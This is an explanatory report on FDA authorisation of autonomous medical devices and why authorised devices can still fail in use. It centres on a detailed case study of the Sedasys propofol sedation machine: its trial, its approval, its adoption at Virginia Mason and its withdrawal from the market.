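# Why approved autonomous medical systems fail in use, and what AI assurance can learn from them

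## What authorisation certifies and how an authorised system can still fail

An autonomous medical system is a device that acts, or produces output that people act on, without a clinician reviewing each decision. One example is software that examines photographs of the retina and picks out the diabetic patients who need an eye specialist. A semi-autonomous medical system controls part of a task within limits while a clinician sets the goals or can step in, as with a machine that infuses a sedative at a rate the doctor has chosen. In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most such devices. The authorisation applies to an intended use, which specifies the task, patients, users and setting.

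Some systems have passed this review and later failed. Their makers stopped selling them, had to correct them because of a danger to patients, or found that few clinics wanted them. A device can deserve its authorisation and still fail in these ways, because FDA decides a narrower question than the word "approved" suggests.

### Degrees of autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) defines autonomous software in *CPT Appendix S*, an appendix to Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes US doctors use to report their services to insurers. The appendix sorts software into three classes by the role its output plays in care. Assistive software supplies relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as an index or a risk score, and leaves the conclusion to the physician. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches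 a clinically meaningful conclusion with no physician involved at the time. The examples in AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025) are an algorithm that assesses an electrocardiogram for cardiac dysfunction (assistive), a noninvasive estimate of how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow (augmentative) and retinal imaging (autonomous).

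The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The 2025 edition classified "the work performed by the machine". According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel that maintains the codes switched to classifying "software output(s)" in May 2026 and revised the definitions because applicants and reviewers wanted clearer distinctions, particularly between assistive and augmentative. Some ambiguity remains, since assistive output may include wording such as "risk for", while a risk score counts as augmentative.

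The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects each recommendation, so the AMA's use of "autonomous" is broad. Level II software goes ahead unless someone stops it, and must give them a reasonable chance to do so, for instance through an alert. Level III software starts managing the patient by itself and continues until a physician intervenes. In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) use "autonomous" for retinal screening in which no physician reviews the images at the point of care; the software selects people for referral and does not make a final diagnosis. Neither the AMA's levels nor this definition measures how well a system performs.

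How a failure harms patients also depends on whether the system diagnoses or treats. If software misreads a retinal photograph, the harm comes through what people do next, often over months, and a later examination may catch the error. A machine that delivers treatment acts on the body directly, and too much sedative can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. Sedasys, a sedation machine for colonoscopy and similar procedures, therefore let the clinician set the dose rate but automatically reduced or stopped the drug when breathing or oxygen levels faltered, as FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes. Regulators are still working out how to judge machines that are more autonomous than Sedasys. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reported that FDA had scheduled a workshop for 2–3 December 2026 on robotic devices with autonomous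 or remote capabilities.

### The routes to market

The FDA scrutinises riskier devices more closely, and most devices get no premarket review. The National Academies cite a US Government Accountability Office estimate that in 2003–2007 about 67% of devices were exempt, 31% entered through the 510(k) route, and 1% through premarket approval, the strictest route. These figures are old and cover every sort of device, so they are a poor guide to software.

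Premarket approval (PMA) is for class III devices, which sustain life, are important in preventing damage to health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk. According to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the applicant must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without relying on the device's resemblance to an older product. The application contains laboratory studies and a clinical section, which should include study protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and individual data on every subject, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. Most original applications need clinical data, but FDA can make an exception when bench or animal tests alone reliably predict the clinical outcome. These exceptions are typically for device types or modifications that already have good scientific information publicly available.

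The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have nothing comparable on the market. The applicant must show that general controls (rules for all devices, such as those on manufacturing quality) are enough to assure safety and effectiveness, either alone or with special controls that FDA writes for that type of device. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* lists clinical data as part of an application only "if applicable", so a company can in principle succeed without a prospective human study. The maker of IDx-DR, the retinal screening system that FDA authorised this way in 2018, did run one, with 900 patients. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, a device against which later products are compared.

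Later products can then use the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first.

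Many 510(k) devices reach the market with no clinical data. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft, treats bench testing as enough in many cases and describes four situations in which clinical data may be necessary: the indications for use differ from the predicate's, the technology differs, non-clinical tests cannot establish equivalence, or a new or increased risk has been found in the predicate. If nobody has shown that the predicate improves patients' health, equivalence to it does not show that the new device does. FDA replies that safety and effectiveness underlie every comparison, that the average submission now exceeds 1,000 pages, and that it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. These are fair points about safety, but they do less to show that the devices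 benefit patients.

The European Union has no central agency equivalent to FDA. The manufacturer declares that its device meets the Medical Device Regulation and attaches the CE mark. For devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body (a certification organisation designated by a national authority) must first check the manufacturer's evidence and quality system. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, but the manufacturer may base it on published studies or on data from an equivalent device. The regulation requires a new clinical investigation by default only for implants and the highest-risk class, with some exceptions. Much diagnostic software can therefore obtain a CE mark without a prospective human study. European and US decisions can also be years apart. Sedasys received European approval in May 2010, under older rules, and US approval in May 2013.

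### What "reasonable assurance" covers

All the US routes are based on one standard, "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines in two parts. A device is reasonably safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and reasonably effective when it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population". Both parts apply to the device's intended uses and conditions of use, and assume that adequate directions and warnings accompany it. The regulation gives no number for "significant portion".

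FDA may rely only on valid scientific evidence, which ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions cannot establish that a device works, although FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless FDA accepts other evidence as sufficient. The U.S. Code also requires FDA to consider whether controls after approval could reduce the effectiveness data that a premarket approval application would otherwise need, so the process allows some uncertainty at approval by design.

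FDA certifies that a device's benefits will probably outweigh its risks if the intended users apply it to the intended patients as directed. It does not certify that a given hospital will meet those conditions, or settle several other matters on which the device's future depends.

Authorisation does not certify that anyone wants a device. Under the regulation, FDA weighs the intended patients, the conditions of use, benefit against injury, and reliability, "among other relevant factors". The regulation does not mention demand or payment, and other bodies decide on payment. The AMA's panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services across code years 2021 to 2028, most of them in Category III, a temporary class for emerging services. A permanent Category I code requires stronger evidence, including peer-reviewed publications. Even a Category I code only lets a doctor report the service, and each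 insurer decides whether to pay for it.

The finding also does not cover staffing or local competence. A label can specify what training users need, and FDA can make training a condition of sale, but the agency does not visit each clinic to check who will operate the camera. How staff take the images can matter a great deal. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12–43% of retinal images are ungradable when staff photograph undilated pupils, compared with 3.4% with dilation.

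The finding also describes the device as it stood at review. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker itself judges whether a modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan, authorised with the device, can cover some software changes in advance. Performance can also drift when the software hasn't changed, because a clinic buys different cameras or begins to see different patients.

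### Four outcomes that people confuse

People use "failed" for at least four different things that can happen to an authorised device. They can overlap (automated insulin pumps have stayed in wide use through recalls), but each needs its own evidence.

| Outcome | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Little used | Few of the eligible patients receive it | Billing claims, usage logs |
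| Withdrawn by the maker | The company stops selling it | The company's announcement, and its reasons if it gives them |
| Recalled | The company corrects or removes it because it breaks the rules or may cause harm | FDA's recall database |
| Widely used without benefit | Many patients receive it and their health is no better for it | A study comparing patients' outcomes with and without it |

A company's decision to stop selling a device is weak evidence that the device is dangerous. Companies leave a market when they expect a product to lose money, which can happen to a safe device if insurers pay too little, a cheaper alternative exists, or clinicians prefer their current arrangements. The term "market withdrawal" can add to the confusion because FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines it as a removal or correction that involves a minor violation of the law or none,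 not as an end to sales.

Leaving the market does not show that a device was safe, either. If a device causes no deaths in *n* uses, the data fit a true death rate of up to about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 uses without a death, a rate of one death per 1,000 uses remains possible. A product that sold badly may have left the market before it was used enough for rare harms to appear.

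Wide use of a system reflects the decisions of buyers. A hospital may adopt one because it saves staff time, brings in revenue or helps meet a quality target, whether or not patients benefit. Suppose a screening programme finds 90 of every 100 people with an eye disease, and 30 of those 90 reach treatment. Raising the number found to 95 would add fewer than two treated patients, whereas doubling attendance for treatment would add 30. If nobody attended, even highly accurate software used in every clinic would save no one's sight. Hanhart and colleagues note that evaluations of autonomous retinal systems have mainly measured accuracy and screening efficiency, with little on whether patients keep their vision. This lack of evidence does not show that the systems have no benefit.

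### What a recall is

In device law, a recall means that a firm removes or corrects a marketed product that FDA considers to be in violation of the law. A correction takes place where the device is, and FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists repairs, changed settings, new labels and patient monitoring among the possible actions. For software, the remedy is often an update. Firms start nearly all recalls voluntarily, though FDA can order one.

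FDA then assigns a class according to the hazard:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause any harm to health.

A recall's class depends on the harm that could occur, so a Class I recall can come before anyone is hurt, and it can end with a software patch while the device stays in use. Firms must report a correction or removal to FDA within 10 working days if they are acting to reduce a risk to health, but for Class III problems they need only keep records. FDA's training slides exclude enhancements and routine servicing from the definition of a recall, so an update that only improves a device doesn't count as one. Two updates that look identical to a hospital's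 technicians may therefore have different legal status.

To reassure people about the 510(k) route, FDA cites the fact that fewer than 2% of these devices undergo a Class I or II recall in any year. That rate is low, but it is annual and covers all kinds of device. At a constant 2%, with each year independent of the last, about 18% of devices would have at least one such recall within ten years. The figure also excludes problems that nobody has detected. Anyone searching the recall notices for AI devices now also needs to search for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, according to a banner on FDA's *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026).

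### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. Its main tool is the assurance case, which engineers developed in industries such as nuclear power and railways. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writer starts with a main claim, for example that a certain screening program is safe to run in a certain group of clinics, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. An authorisation is good evidence for some of these, chiefly that the device did what its label describes under the conditions of its tests. Claims about who will operate the device, what will happen to the patients it flags, and who will notice if its performance drifts need evidence from the clinics themselves.

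## Checking that the approved task matches practice: the Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys let a gastroenterologist and a nurse sedate patients with propofol without an anaesthesiologist in the room. Propofol acts fast and wears off fast, which suits a half-hour examination of the bowel, but slightly too much can take a patient from drowsiness into general anaesthesia. The drug's US label restricted its use to people trained in general anaesthesia who were not also carrying out the procedure. The American College of Gastroenterology petitioned FDA to delete that restriction, and a past president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists testified at the hearing in November 2005 (*ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol*, 2005), but the restriction stayed in place.

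That left gastroenterologists to either give midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid such as fentanyl, or bring in an anaesthesiologist to give propofol. More and more of them brought in an anaesthesiologist. *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) cites a RAND Corporation study in which the share of gastrointestinal procedures with anaesthesia services rose from about 14% in 2003 to 30% in 2009, mostly for low-risk patients. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Sedasys, paid for the study. Soeren Mattke, who co-wrote the study, called the machine "a patch" around the label restriction.

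### How the machine controlled the dose

Anaesthesiologists divide sedation into minimal, moderate and deep, with general anaesthesia beyond that. A moderately sedated patient still responds purposefully to a voice or a touch. A deeply sedated patient responds only to repeated or painful stimulation and may need help breathing. Ethicon built Sedasys for minimal-to-moderate sedation.

The machine tracked blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. To measure responsiveness, it spoke to the patient and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reports that the machine used at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle ran this test every three to five minutes. A slow squeeze, or none, suggested that sedation was getting too deep. If a patient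 could not hear the prompt or grip the handset, the nurse judged responsiveness and entered the answer.

FDA describes the dosing in this order:

1. The clinician entered a maintenance rate, which at the start could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.
2. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, and then ran the maintenance rate.
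3. The clinician could raise the rate, but had to wait three minutes between increases, and the patient's handset responses limited their size.
4. For a moment of discomfort, the clinician could press a button for an extra 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, at most once every 90 seconds.

The waiting periods kept a clinician from adding a second dose before the first had taken full effect. Meanwhile the machine watched for trouble and responded by itself:

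| What the machine detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the oxygen supply from 2 to 8 litres a minute |
| Yellow alarm: oxygen down to 92%, or breathing starting to slow or pause | Alerted staff and suspended propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the alarm cleared |
| Blood oxygen at 88% or less | Raised the oxygen supply to 12 litres a minute |
| Red alarm: oxygen down to 85%, or breathing stopped | Stopped propofol until a clinician restarted it |
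| Red alarm for heart rate, blood pressure or another sign less closely tied to over-sedation | Alerted staff and left the drug running |

The design choice in the last row was deliberate, because low blood pressure during a colonoscopy can come from a nerve reflex, and cutting the sedative may then be the wrong response.

Sedasys could lower the propofol dose but could never raise it by itself. Even when it restarted the drug after a yellow alarm, it used a lower rate than before. Lin and colleagues therefore reject the label "closed-loop", which usually means a system that both raises and lowers a drug's dose to hold a target. The one-way design guarded against over-sedation, but a patient who was awake and in pain depended entirely on the staff.

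The extra-dose button was a gap in these protections because, in the version FDA reviewed, only the 90-second wait could block it. The button still worked when a patient had stopped breathing or was not squeezing the handset, though the machine warned the clinician during breathing and oxygen alarms. Clinicians used it in 77% of the trial's colonoscopies, and it supplied 27% of the propofol. Lin and colleagues, using a later version, write that poor breathing or a missed squeeze blocked extra doses. Egan, who was a paid adviser to Ethicon, describes the dosing in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* as infusion only, with no extra doses. A redesign between the trial and the launch may explain some of the disagreement, but a hospital that relied on either description could have been wrong about a basic safeguard.

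### The 2007 trial

Between March and October 2007, investigators at eight centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys (496) or midazolam with an opioid (504). Of the patients, 721 were having a colonoscopy and 279 an upper endoscopy, in which the doctor passes a camera down the throat. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, and everyone knew which method was being used. The investigators excluded people with sleep apnoea, a body mass index of 35 or more, or a procedure likely to last over 45 minutes.

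The primary outcome measured safety, because the FDA already accepted that propofol sedates people. It combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. A patient who spent 60 seconds at 85%, five points below the threshold, would score 5 × 60 = 300 second-percent. Dips of 15 seconds or less did not count.

| Outcome | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: control | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: control |
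|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean desaturation score (second-percent) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with a counted oxygen dip | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery from sedation (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in desaturation was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). Doctors were much happier with Sedasys. In colonoscopy, they scored it 92 out of 100, compared with 76 for the usual drugs. Patients liked both methods about equally.

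Patients on Sedasys stopped breathing about as often as control patients, but their oxygen saturation fell less. One possible reason is that they got more oxygen. The protocol gave control patients at least 2 litres a minute, to make the groups comparable, but Sedasys automatically raised the flow to 8 or 12 litres a minute when saturation dropped. Staff could also raise it for control patients, but only by hand. The trial therefore supports the combination of drug, monitoring and oxygen, but is weaker evidence that the machine's control of propofol kept patients breathing.

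Most of the desaturation also came from two centres. At one, the mean colonoscopy score was 84.9 with Sedasys and 378.5 without; at the other, which had only nine patients in each group, it was 50.3 with Sedasys and 459.9 without. Based on the figures for each site, these two centres account for about 82% of the control group's total desaturation in colonoscopy, but only about a fifth of its patients. Leaving them out lowers the means to roughly 2 with Sedasys and 23 without. The difference remained significant, but including the two centres made it look much larger than most hospitals could expect.

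The over-sedation results troubled FDA. Twelve patients on Sedasys (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the control group (1.0%). Five of the twelve reached general anaesthesia, as did one control patient. With so few cases, the difference in over-sedation could be due to chance (a simple test gives p of about 0.08). Nobody on Sedasys died or went to hospital, and the one patient who needed a mask and bag to breathe was in the control group.

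### From panel vote to approval

Ethicon applied for premarket approval in March 2008. When FDA's outside advisers met in May 2009, the application still covered patients with severe systemic disease (class III on the anaesthesiologists' physical status scale), according to FDA's meeting notice. The panel voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. The conditions were that one team member do nothing except watch the machine and the patient's airway (10–0), that users receive formal training (9–1), and that Ethicon run a controlled launch with a post-market study (9–0, one abstention). A proposal to exclude upper endoscopy, where the trial had not met its main goal, failed because nobody seconded it.

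The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) had told the panel that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness. FDA's device centre reached a similar view and rejected the application in February 2010. The ASA publicly supported the decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

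Ethicon appealed, and FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011) sets out both sides. The device centre called the over-sedation a "serious safety signal" and concluded only people trained in general anaesthesia should use the machine. Ethicon replied that none of the five patients who reached general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or lost oxygen. The centre also objected that nobody had tested whether the proposed training worked. Ethicon answered that the trial investigators had received training and their patients had done well.

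They also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. The centre wanted it tested against propofol given by anaesthesia professionals, as the drug's label required. Ethicon defended the comparison with midazolam because its machine would replace midazolam sedation. The company complained that FDA had never suggested using anaesthesiologists in the control group before rejecting the device, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. Ethicon's position was reasonable in 2007, when many patients still received midazolam. But a clinic that already used anaesthesiologists for colonoscopy would learn little from the trial about what it would gain or lose by switching to Sedasys.

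A second panel was due to hear the dispute in December 2011. Ethicon withdrew its appeal two weeks beforehand, and FDA agreed to review the application again, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reported. FDA approved the machine on 3 May 2013, still relying on the 2007 trial, but the restrictions around the machine had changed.

### What the approval allowed

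Sedasys was approved for adults who were healthy or had only mild systemic disease (classes I and II) and were having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy under minimal-to-moderate sedation. The person giving the sedation needed training in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing, and could not take part in the procedure. An independent professional society had developed a course with online teaching and five simulated emergencies.

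FDA also required an anaesthesia professional to be on site, though not in the procedure room, and ready to respond to an emergency. It expected Ethicon to write this requirement into its contract with every facility. A hospital with operating theatres could meet it easily, but a freestanding endoscopy clinic might have to pay someone to be there.

Ethicon could get the on-site rule lifted only through two post-approval studies. In the first, observers would record how trained staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the rule in place. The second would follow 7,430 patients to show that anaesthesia professionals needed to rescue no more than one in 1,000. It would fail if there were two rescues, or even one that resulted from a flaw in the training.

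Neither study established whether gastroenterology teams with this training could have managed safely without anaesthesia backup, and this remains unknown. FDA did not approve the study protocols until October and November 2014, according to the *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* records on beudamed, a website that reproduces regulatory data. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as "Terminated" without giving a reason, but it was probably because sales ended. The larger study would have taken about two years even at Virginia Mason, the busiest US user, which did roughly 3,600 procedures with the machine in its first year.

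### The first year at Virginia Mason

Sedasys reached patients slowly. Ethicon redesigned the machine's hardware and software and moved production to a new factory in Mexico. beudamed dates these changes to June 2014. Virginia Mason introduced two machines that September. By December it had seven and used them for almost all its low-risk outpatient endoscopies.

Over 12 months, 17 gastroenterologists there performed 2,677 colonoscopies with Sedasys. Lin and colleagues compared these with 2,286 colonoscopies the same doctors had done with midazolam and fentanyl the year before. With Sedasys, patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room, down from 45.6, and 83% arrived there awake, up from 49%. The recovery-room times include dressing and waiting for a lift home, so they are much longer than the trial's recovery times, which measured only recovery from the drug. Doctors completed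 about 99% of colonoscopies in both years and found polyps at similar rates.

The safety record was good, with some qualifications. Twenty patients had a mild drop in oxygen, 21 had low blood pressure without symptoms, and two needed a mask to help them breathe for less than a minute. The paper reports no serious adverse events from sedation, but its definition of "serious" includes any need for mask ventilation, which would make those two cases serious. One patient died 14 days later of a bowel disease that the colonoscopy had revealed, and the doctors did not attribute the death to the sedation. Lin and colleagues had no complication figures for the earlier year, so they could not show whether Sedasys was safer than the drugs it replaced. There were no deaths or permanent injuries from sedation in 2,677 cases, but a true rate as high as about one in 900 would still fit the data.

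Five of the paper's authors, including Lin, had worked as consultants for Sedasys, which is a reason for caution about their judgement that the machine was safe and efficient, and about satisfaction scores from staff who knew which method they were using. These ties matter less for the recovery times, which the unit's software recorded routinely, although other changes between the two years could have caused some of the improvement.

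Staff at ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, one of four US hospitals using Sedasys in 2015, also found that patients left sooner. The Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) describes a colonoscopy there in which the machine kept sounding its low-oxygen alarm and a nurse kept telling the patient to take a deep breath. The reporter thought an anaesthesiologist would have allowed more leeway. Cautious alarm limits protect patients from drugs they don't need, but they also take up the nurse's attention.

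### Why Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it

Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would leave the Sedasys business, shortly after announcing about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device division. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company wanted to put its money into "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities".

The restructuring is the best-documented explanation, but it is incomplete, because a company would normally keep a product that was selling well. Sedasys was not selling well: Gapinski describes uptake as sluggish, and *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, cites a company insider on its poor sales. Lin and colleagues also presumed that the company could not foresee a profit. That leaves the harder question of why so few hospitals wanted a machine that seemed to work.

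Ready reported in 2015 that more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which Sedasys was not approved to provide. She cited a 2010 forecast that anaesthesiologists would take part in 53.4% of colonoscopies by 2015, up from 23.9% in 2007. Martin, Niklewski and White, looking back at the machine's failure, also blame changed expectations. Martin appears to be the J. F. Martin who co-authored the published report of the pivotal trial, so this may be an insider's account. That gives it some weight, though a project's own staff may prefer to blame the market.

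Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) went further in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, writing that doctors frequently need deep sedation to finish the procedure. Virginia Mason's results count against this, at least for colonoscopy in low-risk patients. Its doctors completed 98.8% of these colonoscopies with Sedasys and recorded only four cases of marked discomfort from too little sedation. The evidence that people came to want deeper sedation is stronger than the evidence that they medically needed it, though the difference hardly mattered for sales.

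In 2013 Johnson & Johnson planned to charge about $150 per procedure for Sedasys, while an anaesthesiologist added $600 to $2,000, according to *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device* in Becker's ASC Review. But any saving on anaesthesiologists would go to the insurers and patients who pay their bills, while Virginia Mason paid the Sedasys fee itself and could not pass it on. Lin told Ready that the fee was about $50 a case. At roughly 300 procedures a month, that comes to $15,000, about the same as the $14,000 a month the hospital saved on recovery-room overtime. At $150 a case, the fee would have been about three times that saving, although the hospital could also have gained if faster recovery let the unit treat more patients. At $50 a case, Johnson & Johnson would have received only about $180,000 a year from its largest US customer.

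Practices that earned money from anaesthesia services had even less reason to switch, because the machine would have reduced their income as well as their costs. Lin and colleagues write that these practices had "significant financial incentives" to keep using anaesthesiologists.

The on-site rule probably made matters worse by discouraging clinics that had no anaesthesia staff, where the machine would have been most useful. This is an inference from the terms of the approval, and no sales figures confirm it. The rule seems to have made little difference at Virginia Mason, where an anaesthesia professional was already in the building. It may also have been hard to get lifted, because Ethicon needed thousands of patients to do that and the rule made it harder to find customers who would supply them.

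**Opposition from anaesthesiologists.** The ASA fought the machine. After the approval it set up a committee to examine the restrictions and sought talks with Johnson & Johnson about supervision and training (*ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*, Becker's ASC Review). In 2014 it issued guidance on using Sedasys without endorsing it. Local opposition could be decisive. Lin doubted that his hospital could have adopted the machine if its own anaesthesiologists had opposed it, but they were short-staffed and supported it. An administrator in Toledo had to overcome objections from staff.

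It is harder to show that the society's campaign ended sales. FDA gave its own clinical reasons for rejecting Sedasys in 2010, and the society had dropped its outright opposition before most hospitals had to decide whether to buy the machine. Some anaesthesiologists at hospitals that did not buy it were not hostile to it. Kirk Shelley of Yale called it a positive step and advised administrators to let others try it first. The opposition probably contributed to the delay and to buyers' caution, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

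**Faults in the product** are the weakest of the explanations for the machine's exit from the market. Sedasys had a Class I recall in May 2015 after hospitals used disinfectants that damaged the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Ethicon responded with a letter to customers, followed by a warning in the manual. The recall covered just 14 units, according to RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System, SEDPRU01*, which suggests that few machines were in use. FDA then approved a series of software fixes between October 2015 and March 2016. The last one dealt with shutdowns caused by a wireless driver and with problems in measuring blood pressure, according to beudamed. Such faults must have annoyed users, and a shutdown during sedation could be dangerous. But the company was still fixing them when it left the market,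 and neither its statement nor Lin and colleagues' account of the exit mentions them.

Virginia Mason's doctors still wanted to provide moderate sedation with propofol, the task Sedasys was approved for. In late 2016 they began giving the drug through ordinary hospital infusion pumps, with a nurse following the Sedasys dosing and safety rules. They had treated over 200 patients this way by the time they wrote their paper. So there was demand for the task in at least one large unit, but it was too small, or too poorly paid, to support the machine.

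### Comparing the intended use with practice at launch

Ethicon began developing Sedasys in 2000, tested it in 2007 and put it into routine US use in 2014. Over those years the approved task stayed much the same while sedation practice moved away from it. Checking for this mismatch means comparing the device's intended use with what clinicians want done at launch. A hospital can do most of this with the label and its own records.

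Suppose, using invented figures, that a unit performs 1,000 endoscopies a month, 800 of them in patients healthy enough for the label. If its doctors want deep sedation for 60% of those patients, 320 are left for the machine. If an anaesthesia professional is on site only four days in five, the number falls to about 256. The unit should then check how it sedates those 256 patients now. If they get midazolam, the 2007 trial is relevant and faster recovery is a plausible benefit. If an anaesthesiologist already gives them propofol, the trial did not test the change the unit is considering.

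A company has to make the same calculation years earlier, using a forecast. The 2010 projection that anaesthesiologists would attend most colonoscopies by 2015 was available three years before FDA approved the machine. Both buyer and seller should also assume that any restriction will stay until the study that could lift it has succeeded. The business plan should therefore work with the on-site rule in place, because FDA approved the machine only under that rule.

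The comparison needs repeating after launch, because users change how they work. Patients in the 2007 trial received an average of 105 milligrams of propofol for a colonoscopy, while those at Virginia Mason received an average of 251. Doctors there gradually stopped giving fentanyl first and used more propofol to compensate. Egan explains that the designers had based the machine's doses on patients receiving both drugs. Longer procedures may account for some of the difference in dose. The patients did well, but within a year the hospital was using a drug regimen quite different from the one FDA had based its approval on.

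## Judging the trial evidence behind an authorisation

A hospital whose practice matches the approved task still has to decide how far to trust the trial. For a device with premarket approval, FDA publishes a summary (41 pages for Sedasys) that states whom the investigators excluded, what they measured and how many patients dropped out. Even a sound trial can give the hospital too little information if it was too small to detect rare harms, enrolled patients unlike the hospital's own, ran under better conditions than the hospital's, or measured something that matters less to patients than it seems to.

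### Rare harms and the rule of three

FDA reports no serious adverse events among the 496 patients assigned to Sedasys in the 2007 trial. To see how reassuring that is, suppose that each patient independently has a probability *p* of serious harm. One patient escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

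(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For Sedasys, 3/496 is about 0.6%, or one patient in 165. At Virginia Mason's pace of about 300 procedures a month, that rate would mean nearly two serious events a month. The trial could not rule out a rate this high, though nobody has suggested that the real rate was near it, and the hospital's first year points to a much lower one.

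The rule also holds only if the investigators noticed every event and later patients resemble those in the trial. The one-in-165 limit does not apply to people the trial excluded, such as those with sleep apnoea.

Serious harm from sedation is so rare that the investigators instead compared dips in blood oxygen, which are common enough to count in 1,000 patients. These dips are a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that people care about. FDA's outside advisers voted for approval but had misgivings about this endpoint, the small number of centres, and the lack of a standard drug regimen in the control group.

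### Why FDA asked for 7,430 patients

FDA left the assessment of rare harms to the larger of the two post-approval studies, which could pass with at most one rescue by an anaesthesia professional. FDA's summary gives a confidence level of 99% for the 7,430 patients. It doesn't show the calculation, but the number is easy to reproduce.

If the true rescue rate were exactly one in 1,000, the highest FDA would accept, the expected number of rescues among *n* patients would be λ = *n*/1,000. The probability of no rescues is about e^(−λ), and the probability of exactly one is about λe^(−λ). The study passes with either result, so a device at the limit would pass with probability (1 + λ)e^(−λ). A two-sided 99% confidence interval leaves 0.5% in each tail. Setting the probability of passing to 0.005 gives λ = 7.43, or 7,430 patients.

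Both the strict confidence level and the allowance for one rescue made the study larger:

| Chance of passing a device whose true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Patients needed if no rescue is allowed | Patients needed if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 0.5% | 5,300 | 7,430 |

Allowing one rescue is worth the extra patients, because otherwise a good device would fail after one unlucky event. Even with this allowance, a device with a true rescue rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have passed only about 11% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 would still have failed about 17% of the time. A company therefore needs a device far safer than the limit to be likely to pass a study like this.

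### IDx-DR: from the trial's patients to a clinic's

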